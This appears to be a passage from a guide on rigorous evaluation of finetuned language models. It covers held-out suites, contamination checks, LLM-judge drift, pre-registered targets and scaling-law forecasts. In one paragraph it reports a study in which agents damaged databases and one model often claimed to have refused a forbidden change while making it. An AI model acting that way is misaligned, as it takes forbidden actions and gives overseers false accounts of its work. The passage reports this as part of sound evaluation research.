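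Unequal prompt tuning can change how models rank. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), a study of models that turn text into vectors for search, simulated a leaderboard on which one developer picked its best prompt and everyone else kept the defaults, and this difference alone changed the ranking.

Equal tuning need not be expensive. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts for eight models on chess puzzles, and its 141 tuning runs and 24 baseline evaluations cost about $800 in total. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below two of the other models before tuning and above both afterwards. Two of the tuning methods found no better prompt and returned the original. *Optimization before Evaluation* found cases where tuning made a model worse, so the plan should let a team keep its original prompt.

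### Tülu 3's two suites

Lambert and colleagues held out whole benchmarks. They used a development suite of twelve entries to choose data, training methods and settings, and did not examine scores on a second suite of seven while developing the models. The two suites tested the same skills with different benchmarks. For knowledge, the first included MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the second included MMLU-Pro and GPQA. They also published the number of worked examples, the chat format and the measure of success for every benchmark.

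A model can become good at the style of a benchmark, and splitting that benchmark in half won't reveal this because the model will do well on both halves. If its gains carry over to a different test of the same skill, the team has better evidence that the skill improved.

The protection had gaps. The second suite contained no safety test, so the researchers could not check whether their safety gains carried over. Several of its benchmarks were already public, and the only safeguard was that the researchers did not use the scores in their decisions, which outsiders cannot verify. The released model's scores on MATH and IFEval are also likely to be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used those two benchmarks to pick the checkpoint.

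For *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's later model family, the developers searched the data used in a late stage of pretraining for matches with every benchmark in their harness. They included the benchmarks' training questions because they used some of these for evaluation. The first version of their tool failed on two reading benchmarks, SQuAD v2 and DROP, because it processed them incorrectly. A team can catch such failures by planting a few copies of benchmark questions in the training data and checking that the tool finds them.

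Outsiders can do their own checks because the institute publishes its training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) processed the whole of three datasets used to finetune Olmo 3, but only a 1% sample of the pretraining data.

### A freeze around held-out models

Khurdi tested whether an agent that damages a database in one run does so in every run, in which case a single test run would expose it. Khurdi built 20 tasks and developed the test on four models, then froze the tasks, harness, damage detector and statistical formulas with a tag in the project's version-control system before any contact with three held-out models.

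Khurdi did not allow debugging on the held-out models, even on a single task. The three models ran last, and Khurdi read their results only after all of them had finished. Any repair to the harness after a held-out model had run would void that model's held-out status, and the test would restart on a replacement already named in the plan.

This rule removes a strong temptation to look for bugs only when a score is disappointing. A team with only one finetuned model has no fresh model to use, but it could keep a second sealed set of questions in reserve in case it finds a bug after the first scoring.

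The number of runs was also frozen. Each model attempted six of the tasks 16 times and the others 8 times, except that the two larger held-out models attempted the most important task 32 times. Khurdi committed to the 32 runs beforehand, because adding runs only when a result looks uncertain is another way to influence the result.

None of the tasks caused damage on every run. One development model often claimed to have refused a forbidden change while making it, and Khurdi had hoped to present this as a general pattern. In the two larger held-out models, it happened in only 1 of 16 damaging runs, so under the frozen criteria Khurdi had to report it as specific to one model family instead.

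The plan still left one target ambiguous. It required a "pooled" miss rate above 0.5, where the miss rate is the chance that a single run looks clean on a task where the model sometimes does damage. The rate is 0.575, which meets the target, if every combination of model and task counts equally, but 0.494, which misses it, if combinations with more damage count for more. Khurdi reports both and adds that there were too few combinations for a confirmatory test anyway. Freezing the script that computes the rate would have fixed the weighting in advance.

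Khurdi also broke the plan's rule to rerun a model on a task if more than 20% of its runs ended in an error. Held-out models exceeded this threshold twice, and Khurdi kept the results without a rerun. Dropping them would have raised the miss rate to 0.625, so keeping them did not help the study's argument.

### Plans, data and pass marks in one commit

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied why models write the wrong sign mid-calculation, most often a minus in place of a plus. They identified the layers that write the sign in five open models, then tried to reverse wrong signs by altering the activity in those layers.

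Before taking any held-out measurements on a model, they made a single git commit (a recorded state of a project's files) containing the plan, the held-out cases and a file naming the layers they would alter. They made these commits between 31 August and 15 September 2026. Like Khurdi, they studied models that other people had already trained, so neither study is an example of freezing materials before training.

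The plans contained six predictions per model, nearly all with numerical pass marks. In Gemma, for example, removing the sign signal from several layers at once had to weaken the written sign by at least 1.5 units on average and beat a random comparison in at least 30% of cases. The results, 1.235 units and 26.2%, were scored as a near miss. The prediction for Phi-4 was that the intervention would fail, with an upper limit of 10% reversed signs. The intervention reversed 6 of 145 signs, or 4.1%.

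They report that 23 of 29 predictions passed. They withdrew the pass mark for a thirtieth on the day of the freeze, before taking any measurements. One of the 23 was a steering test on Llama that they added later and label exploratory. Without it, the count is 22 of 28.

Gemma accounts for four of the six failures. According to the appendix on pre-registration, the researchers froze layers 55 and 58, then found from the held-out data that 58 and 60 were the strongest, but still scored the predictions on 55 and 58. The main text, however, describes 58 and 60 as the frozen layers, so readers have to open the commit to find out which pair the researchers froze.

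## Can a language-model judge be frozen?

A team can save a judge's grading instructions as easily as its questions, but the model that follows those instructions is harder to keep unchanged. It often runs on another company's servers, and that company may update it, withdraw it, or process the same request slightly differently from one minute to the next.

### The parts of a judge

The judge in *TenetBench* consists of a model, a prompt template and 17 declared fields, which the software inserts into the template for each case. These fields include the relevant clause of a professional code, the user's request and the tested model's answer. The judge's output fields record whether the answer does what the user asked, whether its content conflicts with the clause, and whether it refuses or warns, along with a supporting quotation and a short reason. A team should freeze the output fields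 as well, because a judge that may answer "unclear" will grade some answers differently from one that must choose yes or no.

If any of these parts changes after the team scores the baseline but before it scores the finetuned model, the measured gain combines the effects of finetuning and the change in the judge. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of the original medical coding model's justifications in March and 66% of the finetuned model's in May. If the provider replaced the judge in April with a version whose acceptance rate is 6 percentage points higher on any set of answers, the new judge accounts for the entire gain. The team could cause the same error by adding "do not penalize short answers" to the template after noticing that the finetuned model writes short answers.

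Changing the input fields can also change the verdicts. Two of TenetBench's 17 fields describe how the researchers built each task to threaten its clause. Removing these fields, along with the rule against basing a verdict on them, moved a net 6% of 700 verdicts towards "no violation". Rerunning the unchanged judge moved none. Where the two versions disagreed, human specialists sided with the fuller one 60 times and the shorter one 17 times, but they had also seen the two fields, so it is hard to say which version is better. A team clearly can't use one version for the baseline and the other for the finetuned model, though.

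### Twelve judges and the same essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much scores depend on the choice of judge. He had 12 models from four developers mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from a public competition. Each judge marked each essay at least three times, except one that became unavailable partway through. All the judges ran on Amazon Bedrock, and the study cost about $460.

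On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays an average of 30 points above the human marks. The harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Yet for all twelve judges, the correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't change if a marker takes 100 points off every essay, so a team that chooses its judge by correlation learns nothing about how harsh the judge is.

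On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained people who had marked each set differed by about 1%. The gap between extremes tends to be wider among eleven judges than between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large.

He also compared five pairs of older and newer models:

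| Change of judge | Average change in ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. They follow no pattern that a team could correct for in advance, since Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. Agreement with human marks clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not agreement.

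The wording of the marking instructions and the score format also affected how harshly the judges marked. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese instructions, the judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to harsh (a rank correlation of 0.89). When he paraphrased the English ones, the correlation was only 0.56, below the 0.8 he required. Asking for one overall ENEM score instead of five separate ones made some judges harsher and others more lenient, with shifts from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks.

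Sunkavalli had every judge re-mark 12 fixed essays at the start, at the day boundary and at the end, to check that it was still the same judge. After the Portuguese essays and before the English ones, Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable because the provider classed it as a legacy model and cut off accounts like his. All 12 re-marking requests failed. His plan ruled out substitutes for models in the version comparisons, so he kept the Portuguese scores and reported no English ones for that judge. Refused requests are easy to notice, so this incident doesn't show how well re-marking 12 essays would detect a change in a judge that still responded.

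A finetuning team could lose access to its judge model after scoring the baseline but before scoring the finetuned model. If it has saved the baseline's answers, it can score both models with a replacement judge and report the deviation. If it has saved only the scores, it has to run the baseline again first.

The study's ENEM marks come from practice websites that don't identify the markers. All the judges ran on one hosted platform, so changes in the serving software may account for part of the shifts. Sunkavalli's record of when he froze his plan is in his own version-control system, and he uploaded the plan to a public registry only after collecting the data.

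### When nothing has changed

Judges can also be inconsistent when the model, the prompt and the answers all stay the same. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to test whether a model can tell from part of a written solution whether the final answer will be right. GPT-4o mini wrote several solutions to each arithmetic problem, and Qwen3.7-Plus judged them over a shared commercial service. The judge first had to pass consistency thresholds that the researchers had fixed in advance. It failed in both of their campaigns, so they never tested their main question.

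In the first campaign, the judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct, then repeated this for a sample of them in the same session. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.400, but the plan required 0.90. In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions at a time. The researchers repeated 100 identical requests at least 24 hours later and got the same ranking for 78 of them, but the plan required 99.

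In both runs, every request got a reply in the right format, and the model details that the provider reported never changed. Zhu and Zhang logged 52,988 request attempts across the two campaigns, including failed and abandoned runs, but they warn against reading this as a sample size. The two verdicts are based on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

They found three causes, one of which was a bias towards particular labels. In an early version, the judge answered A or B, with one letter meaning "correct". Swapping the letters tended to reverse the ranking, giving a median correlation of −0.632. The researchers then asked every question both ways and averaged the results. The figure of 0.400 comes from this version.

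Another cause was that the judge had almost nothing to rank. About 78% of the solutions were correct, and only 16% of the problems had both correct and incorrect ones. The smallest difference between two solutions to the same problem was typically 0.0000000003 in probability, while the judge's estimate typically moved by 0.0067 when the same question was repeated. That movement is the judge's noise floor, the amount a measurement changes when the thing measured stays the same. The estimates were stable enough to pass their threshold of 0.03, but the rankings were close to random. Averaging more calls would not have fixed the rankings, since even a design with 748,000 calls failed the ranking threshold in all 500 simulated attempts.

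The remaining cause was that identical requests can produce different outputs, even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next token. A busy server processes requests from many users in batches, and the makeup of a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. Zhu and Zhang consider this a likely explanation but could not confirm it without access to the servers.

Comparing full rankings magnifies such small changes, because a single swap between neighbours makes two rankings count as different. In the same 100 repeated requests, the judge chose the same best solution 95 times and put 98.6% of pairs in the same order. If the researchers had picked their measure after seeing the results, they could have called the judge almost perfectly stable. A team that only needs to know which of two answers is better should register agreement on pairs, while a team that will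 publish a full ranking should register agreement on the full ranking.

### Waiting, switching and self-hosting

Zhu and Zhang first suspected that the judge had drifted overnight. They sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days, and the rankings agreed 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% across days. Over five further days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. One of those days was less stable, at 78%, but nothing they had recorded beforehand distinguished it from the others. The rankings were inconsistent even within a single afternoon, so waiting for a better time would not have helped.

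Changing provider didn't solve the problem either. When models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Qwen and Mistral repeated a ranking within a day, the results matched 88%, 85%, 78% and 74% of the time. Some providers return a "fingerprint", a code that identifies the configuration behind a reply. Qwen and Mistral never supplied one, and OpenAI's took 19 different values in one day. DeepSeek's stayed the same, but 12% of its repeated rankings differed.

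The researchers also ran a judge with public weights on their own hardware, using software designed to give the same results however requests are batched. Repeated rankings agreed 98.7% of the time when the server was otherwise idle, and 89.3% of the time with eight other streams of requests running. These figures exclude malformed rankings; counting those as disagreements lowers agreement to 92.8% and 83.0%. The experiment covered one model on one type of graphics card, but it shows that a team should test a self-hosted judge under the load it will have during scoring.

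Zhu and Zhang propose that every evaluation report how firmly it identified the judge, on three levels:

| Level | What identifies the judge | What the team can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model name | How the service behaved during that session |
| L1 | A version or deployment that the provider has pinned | The weights stayed the same, but outputs may still vary |
| L2 | A hash of the weights on the team's own server, with fixed software and hardware and batch-independent processing | Much more stable outputs on a quiet server, which the team still has to check |

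L0 and L1 can be hard to tell apart in practice. The researchers place their own campaigns at L0, although the name of their Qwen judge included a date.

They estimate that a pilot of about a thousand calls, roughly 2% of their total, would have shown before the freeze that both thresholds were unreachable. The estimate is credible for the threshold on repeated requests, because their two-day follow-up measured repeated requests with 1,000 calls and cost about 3 yuan. For the ranking threshold, the pilot would also have had to measure how far apart the solutions were.

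Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that the arithmetic task was close to a worst case because it produced many nearly indistinguishable solutions. They traced the label bias and the tiny gaps in only one family of judges, with one prompt and one kind of problem. They also froze part of the second campaign after seeing two development results, although they had fixed the 99% threshold before repeating the requests.

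Judges that sort answers into a few categories can be much steadier. TenetBench's judge, which the researchers ran on their own machine, gave identical labels in three runs over the same 300 answers. The judge had already marked all 300 as violations, so the test may have left out many borderline cases.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable, but on most of the English essay sets they were still less accurate than a second trained marker's. In another of Zhu and Zhang's follow-ups, the judge usually ranked a correct solution above one with a planted mistake. How often it did so depended on the kind of mistake rather than its size, so a higher rank from that judge didn't mean a smaller error.

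### Freezing before asking people

Researchers usually check a judge's accuracy by comparing its grades with human labels. But a team that keeps revising the grading prompt until it matches those labels can no longer use them as an independent check. TenetBench avoided this by freezing the judge before running it on the tested models' answers, and collecting human labels only after that.

Three specialists labelled 1,860 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and an adjudicator settled the cases they left open. On a coefficient that corrects for chance, where 1 is complete agreement, the judge's agreement with these labels was 0.89 for whether an answer carried out the request, 0.92 for whether it broke the clause, and 0.93 for whether it refused or warned. The researchers had required at least 0.60. Pairs of specialists agreed less about broken clauses, at 0.73 to 0.84, partly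 because one person's labels are noisier than adjudicated labels.

Freezing the prompt also means that any error in it stays until the end. Before the freeze, the researchers limited themselves to a check that needed no human labels. They constructed eleven cases in which the answer plainly broke the clause and ran the judge on them 110 times in total. It never answered "not violated" or "unclear". This tested only whether the judge would miss a violation, so a judge that found violations everywhere would also have passed. In a later, unplanned test that was more informative, the researchers replaced the clause with one from another profession's code, and 91% of 300 violation verdicts changed to "not violated".

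The researchers found some of the judge's faults too late. The prompt required the judge to answer "unclear" instead of reporting that something was absent when an answer had been cut short, but the judge failed to do so in 123 of 126 such cases. The judge was also supposed to support its verdicts with exact quotations. For prohibitions, the researchers found only 62% of the quotations word for word in the answers, against a target of 95%. Most of the shortfall came from formatting symbols that the judge had left out, and a looser search found 94%. A short pilot with human readers might have caught both problems. The researchers reported both without changing the judge.

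### Judges that share a family with the model

Language models can recognize text they wrote and rate it more highly, according to earlier research that TenetBench cites. This was a risk in TenetBench because Qwen3.6-27B wrote the tasks, served as the judge and came second among the 14 models and settings tested. TenetBench tested for favouritism towards the judge's family and found shifts of at most 4 points, none statistically significant. It also had a model from another family rewrite the tasks, which ruled out an advantage of more than 6.8 points for the original writer's family. Favouritism on this scale can't explain Qwen3.6-27B's lead of more than 50 points over the older Qwen3 models, but it could matter a great deal to a team that hopes to show a gain of 5 points.

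Comparing a finetuned model with its own baseline does not cancel this bias if the judge also wrote the training examples. Although both models come from the same family, finetuning makes the answers more like the judge's own writing, and only the finetuned model benefits. Using a judge from a different family than both the finetuned model and the model that wrote the training data reduces this risk.

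### A working procedure

Here is how the medical coding team could apply all this to a target for its model's justifications.

1. **Pilot the judge on the development set.** The team includes justifications with planted mistakes and others that it knows are sound, so that it can catch a judge that is too harsh as well as one that is too lenient.
2. **Measure the noise floor.** It sends the same answers several times, on more than one day and under a realistic load, and counts how often the verdict changes. If that is too often, it can combine several calls per answer. In a simulation by Zhu and Zhang, combining five rankings raised exact agreement from about 80% to 98%.
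3. **Validate the judge against people.** Medical coders label development answers from the original model and from a trial finetuned model, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team checks agreement separately for each model, because a judge that is lenient only towards the finetuned one would create a false gain. It can still correct the prompt at this stage. After the freeze, the coders label a fresh batch, and the team reports that agreement whatever it turns out to be.
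4. **Freeze the judge.** The plan records the exact model version or weights, the template, the input and output fields, the settings, the number of calls per answer, and what the team will do if the judge becomes unavailable.
5. **Re-run a fixed control batch at every scoring.** *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends a set of human-labelled items for this. Because the items and their labels never change, a shift larger than the noise floor must come from the judge.
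6. **Score both models in the same window.** The team mixes their answers in random order and hides which model wrote which. If it scored the baseline months ago, it scores the saved answers again.

The control batch has to be large enough to reveal a shift that would matter. In an unplanned analysis, Sunkavalli found that re-marking 20 essays would detect four of his five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change would take about 100 essays. Pass-or-fail verdicts carry less information than scores out of 1000. If eight verdicts in a batch of 100 change from fail to pass and two change the other way, the judge seems more lenient by 6 percentage points, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

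The plan should also state what the team will do if the control batch reveals a new judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends adjusting the scores only if the new judge is uniformly harsher or more lenient. If the new judge ranks the control answers differently, the team has to score everything again with it. If its scores no longer separate good answers from bad ones, the team should withhold the scores.

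## How is a target set before the result is known?

Once a team has frozen its questions, prompts and judge, it still has to decide which result will count as success. "The finetuned model should be better at medical coding" is too vague, because nearly any set of scores will look better in some respect. A usable target has six parts. Here they are for the medical coding model, now with a larger held-out set:

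| Part | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of questions answered with a correct code, counting unreadable replies as wrong |
| Evaluation set | The 800 held-out questions in the frozen file |
| Baseline | The same model before finetuning, in the same harness, after equal prompt tuning |
| Threshold | At least 5 percentage points above the baseline |
| Uncertainty rule | The lower end of the 95% interval for the gain must reach the threshold |
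| Verdicts | What counts as met, missed or invalid |

Even the units need care. If the baseline gets 62%, "a 5% improvement" could mean 67% or 65.1%.

An improvement target sets the smallest gain that counts as success. Finetuning can damage abilities that the training data doesn't cover, so a team also needs no-worse-than targets, each of which sets the largest loss the team will accept. A forecast states the result the team expects, and the team can miss it in either direction. If it forecasts a gain of 3 to 7 points and gets 12, the model is better than expected, but the team evidently misjudged the effect of its training.

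### One result, two verdicts

Suppose the original model answers 496 of the 800 questions correctly (62%) and the finetuned model answers 544 correctly (68%). Only the finetuned model is right on 104 questions, and only the original is right on 56. The models are both right or both wrong on the other 640, so those questions don't affect the gain, which is (104 − 56) ÷ 800, or 6.0 percentage points.

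To find out how far this could be from the gain on an endless supply of similar questions, the team needs the standard error of the paired difference:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Here b is the number of questions that only the finetuned model got right, c is the number that only the original got right, and n is the total. With these figures, the standard error is √(160 − 48² ÷ 800) ÷ 800 = 0.0157, or 1.57 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 2.9 to 9.1 points.

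If the team goes by the estimate, 6.0 meets the target of "at least 5 points". If it requires the lower end of the interval to reach 5, the evaluation has not shown that the model met the target. Both rules are defensible, but the team has to write down which one it will use before it sees the result, because after seeing the 6.0 it will find it easy to argue for the first.

A model's chance of passing depends heavily on the rule. The table shows approximate chances for 800 questions, assuming the two models disagree on 20% of them, as they do here.

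| True gain | Passes if the estimate must reach 5 | Passes if the lower end must reach 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | under 1% | under 1% |
| 3 points | 11% | under 1% |
| 5 points | 52% | 3% |
| 8 points | 98% | 48% |
| 10 points | over 99% | 90% |

A company choosing between two models that cost the same can reasonably go by the estimate, since it has to pick one anyway. A public claim that the gain is at least 5 points needs the stricter rule. Under that rule, the model has to score about 8.1 points above the baseline, so a team that expects a gain of 6 will probably miss the target. The team could collect more questions, or register the weaker claim that the gain is above zero, which the interval of 2.9 to 9.1 would support.

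More questions narrow the interval slowly. The number needed for a given half-width w is

n = 1.96² × (d − g²) ÷ w²

where d is the share of questions on which the models disagree and g is the gain. For an interval of plus or minus one point, that is 3.84 × (0.20 − 0.06²) ÷ 0.01², or about 7,500 questions, more than nine times as many as the team has.

The plan should also name the formula for the standard error. If the team treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be 2.38 points and the interval 1.3 to 10.7. The paired formula is correct here, but it assumes that the questions are independent. If the team wrote ten questions from each patient record, a model that misreads one record may get all ten wrong, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. In that case, the team should calculate the interval by resampling whole records.

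The interval also applies to only one set of trained weights. To claim that its training method adds 5 points, the team has to train several models with different random seeds and set the number of seeds in the plan.

### Abilities that should not get worse

Suppose the team also gives both models 400 general medical questions. Only the original model is right on 30 of them, and only the finetuned model is right on another 22. That is a loss of 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.8, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.5.

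The data are compatible with a loss of more than 5 points. But the interval also includes zero, so the difference is not significant in an ordinary significance test, and the team might write that finetuning caused "no significant loss of general medical knowledge". With fewer questions, a loss would be even less likely to reach significance, and a team could exploit this by testing the abilities it is worried about on very few questions.

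A no-worse-than target reverses the burden of proof, so the team must show that any loss is smaller than a set margin. With a margin of 2 points, the whole interval has to lie above −2. It doesn't here, so the team has not shown that the ability survived. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. If finetuning did no harm and the models disagreed on 13% of questions, as they do here, the team would need about 2,550 questions for an 80% chance of meeting the target.

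The team should base the margin on how much harm a loss would do. For a model that gets 90% right, a loss of 2 points means 12 wrong answers in every hundred instead of 10, or a fifth more errors. If a company releases five models in a row and compares each only with the one before, every release can stay within a 2-point margin while the total loss reaches 10 points. Keeping the first model as a permanent second baseline prevents this.

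### Empty targets

A target is empty if the team would probably reach it even if finetuning had achieved nothing. The simplest cause is a threshold that is too low. On a test with four answer options, random guessing gets 25%, and always choosing the same letter gets more if that letter is correct more often than the others. A model may therefore reach "at least 30% correct" with almost no ability to answer the questions.

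In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria for a good benchmark. The criteria include stating the measure's floor and ceiling, and how well people and random guessing do. Most of the benchmarks did not report the statistical significance of their results, so a team that uses a public benchmark may have to work out what a meaningful score would be. Errors in the answer key also lower the ceiling. If 4% of the key is wrong, a model that is always right will score about 96%, and a baseline of 90% leaves no room for a gain of 8 points.

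A target is also empty if it is smaller than the noise in the measurement. Suppose the team registers a gain of "at least 1 point" on the 800 questions and judges the result by the point estimate alone. If the models disagree on 20% of questions, a finetuned model with no real gain will still pass more than a quarter of the time. False passes become more frequent if the judge changes its verdicts from one call to the next.

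A weak baseline can also make a seemingly demanding threshold easy to meet. If the original model is badly prompted, a finetuned model that has learned only the answer format may beat it by 5 points. The team can guard against this by giving the original model a well-tuned prompt and requiring the finetuned model to beat both it and any simple rule that does well on the test.

#### Trying the target out first

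A pilot on the development set provides most of the numbers the team needs. The team can run the unchanged baseline twice to see how much the score varies between runs, then compare the baseline with a trial finetuned model to estimate how often the two disagree. A pilot is much less useful for predicting the gain, because with 100 questions and 20% disagreement, the standard error of the gain is about 4.5 points. If the team also picked the best of several trial models, the pilot gain will be too high on average, for the reasons described earlier.

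The team can then simulate the evaluation by writing the script that will turn scores into verdicts and running it on thousands of invented sets of answers with a known true gain. If a true gain of zero often produces "met", the target is too easy. If the gain the team hopes for usually produces "missed", the target is too hard or the evaluation set is too small. Both checks are worth making. Zhu and Zhang, for example, set consistency thresholds that their judge had no realistic chance of reaching.

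It also helps to run deliberately bad candidates through the real harness, such as the baseline entered as though it were the finetuned model, or a program that answers every question with the same code. If either reaches the target, the team has to change the target before freezing it.

Simulation is especially useful when a plan has several targets. If a model has an 80% chance of meeting each of three independent targets, it has only a 51% chance of meeting all three. A team that will count the project as a success only if the model meets every target should know this before it starts, or it will be tempted to drop a missed target afterwards.

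### Fixing the sentences in advance

A team can also decide beforehand what it will write about each possible outcome. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, did this in a study of how language models turn psychological theories into programs. Two versions of GPT received the same statements either as connected prose or as labelled lines specifying what to hold fixed, what to change, and how the output should respond. Panossian hypothesized that the labelled lines would lead the two models to write more similar programs. The models wrote 320 programs, and ordinary code compared how the programs' outputs changed when their inputs changed.

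Panossian sealed the plan before a public source of random numbers determined which format went where. The plan required two decisions in a fixed order: whether the run was valid, and only then whether it met the criteria. The reason for the order is that a corrupted run can produce numbers that look just like an ordinary negative result. The outcome then determined the wording:

| Outcome | What Panossian could write |
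|---|---|
| The run broke an integrity or execution rule | The study was invalid, for a stated reason, and supports no confirmatory conclusion |
| The run was valid, but at least one criterion failed | A prepared sentence saying that the hypothesis "was not supported under the frozen SPECFORM conditions", then a list of the criteria that failed and each estimate with its p-value |
| The run was valid and every criterion passed | Two prepared statements about these particular models, theories and formats, and nothing beyond them |

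The plan for the SPECFORM trial also ruled out counting certain other results as success, such as a positive result in a subgroup or the models producing valid programs. It also specified how to interpret mixed results. For example, if a model's programs became easier to match with the other model's programs for the same theory but not directly more similar to them, Panossian could report only that result, and the hypothesis would remain unsupported.

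To count as support, the results had to pass all 27 criteria for each of two hypotheses, one about changing a single input and one about changing two inputs together. They also had to do so under two methods of analysis, one using the measured values and one using ranks. The results passed 19 of these 108 checks.

When two inputs changed together, the labelled format made the programs more similar by 0.52 on a scale from −2 to 2 (p = 0.0013), above the 0.15 that Panossian's plan required. When Panossian used ranks, the same effect was only 0.07 (p = 0.028). Because the plan required both methods to pass, Panossian reports the hypothesis as unsupported and gives both figures.

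The smaller figure is hard to interpret because ranking may compress this measure, which could have made 0.15 a much harder threshold to meet for ranks than for measured values. Panossian noticed this only after seeing the results. A simulation with a planted effect of known size would probably have revealed the problem before the freeze.

The registered plan also required every sample to finish on the first attempt and listed repeated attempts among the failures that make a run invalid. During the two-input analysis, three calculations timed out while the software was checking stored timestamp files, and Panossian repeated them. The study's software recorded "INVALID", but Panossian reports the run as valid, arguing that the requirement only counts attempts and that the data were complete and undamaged.

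This is probably right about the data, since the timeouts happened before the software had read any of the affected samples. But Panossian had fixed the order so that nobody could decide, after seeing the numbers, whether a failure was serious or cosmetic. The main hypothesis still failed, because it required both parts to succeed and had already failed on single inputs. But the decision allowed the one striking number to count as part of a completed registered test. Under a literal reading of the plan, that stage could not have supported any confirmatory conclusion.

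A finetuning team can avoid this problem by listing which failures void the evaluation and which only require a repeat. If a timeout occurs before the model receives the question, the team could repeat the run and report the repeat, while a change of judge halfway through scoring could void the run.

For the coding model, the team might register three sentences, one for each possible outcome of a valid run. If the whole interval is at or above 5 points, the team may write that the model gained at least 5 points on the held-out questions. If the whole interval is below 5, it writes that the gain fell short of the target. If the interval starts below 5 but reaches 5 or more, as 2.9 to 9.1 does, it has to write that the evaluation did not show a gain of at least 5 points, and give the estimate and the interval. The target still counts as missed, but readers can see that a gain of 5 points remains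 quite possible.

### Forecasts as targets

The best-known forecasts in AI concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually forecast the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Loss tends to fall smoothly as computing power increases, so developers can train small models, fit a curve known as a scaling law to their losses, and use it to forecast the loss of a larger model before training it.

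OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes an early example. OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power. It also said it had registered predictions for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Outsiders learned of the predictions and the results at the same time, so they cannot check that the predictions came first.

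Marin, a project that develops language models in public, has made several such forecasts. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (Marin, 2026), which describes one of the smaller models in Marin's Delphi series, reports that a pre-registered forecast came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss. That model has 25 billion parameters, and the forecast took 300 times less computing power than training it. Marin then built a 129-billion-parameter model with a different design, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each piece of text. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the 129-billion-parameter model's loss was within 1% of the pre-registered prediction.

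These percentages should be judged against the typical change in loss, which is also small. Suppose doubling the computing power lowers a model's loss from 2.20 to 2.16, or by 1.8%. An error of 1% is then more than half of that improvement, while an error of 0.2% is about a ninth of it. A forecaster could make the target more informative by also registering a naive prediction, such as no change from the previous model's loss, and requiring the scaling law to be more accurate.

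Whether a target is met can also depend on the measure chosen. Hall reports that the mixture-of-experts design was 6.7 times as fast to train as the Delphi recipe in theory, but 3.6 times as fast on the chips Marin used. A target of "at least five times as fast" would be met in theory but missed on those chips.

A forecast also depends on the conditions of the training run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction for a much larger model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark that measures loss on many kinds of text. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that pretraining finished on 5 November 2026. Dial's chart of the run shows an update to the mix of training data, a second phase of that mix, and two increases in the length of text the model processes at once. Any of these could change the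 final loss, so a forecast should state which changes it assumes and which would void it.

Setting a margin of error is harder for a forecast than for a score, because the curve has to hold well beyond the model sizes that anyone has tested. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* checked standard 95% intervals in a simulation and found that their joint coverage was only 61% beyond the range used to fit the curve. If "joint" means that several intervals all had to contain the true value at once, even sound intervals would fall somewhat short of 95%, but probably not by that much. The paper instead sets the width of the interval from the curve's errors on runs that were not used to fit it. This avoids some of the usual statistical assumptions, but errors on medium-sized models may still understate the error on a very large one.

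Loss is also a poor substitute for the abilities that users care about. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi discusses OpenAI's published figures for perplexity, which is loss expressed on another scale. The figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. thezvi also points out that loss depends on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. A loss target therefore has to name both.

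Marin forecasts benchmark scores in two steps, because small models often score close to chance even while the probability they give to the right answer is steadily rising. It first uses its scaling law to forecast that probability, or a similar measure for tasks where the model writes out its answer. It then converts the forecast into a benchmark score with a curve fitted to other developers' models.

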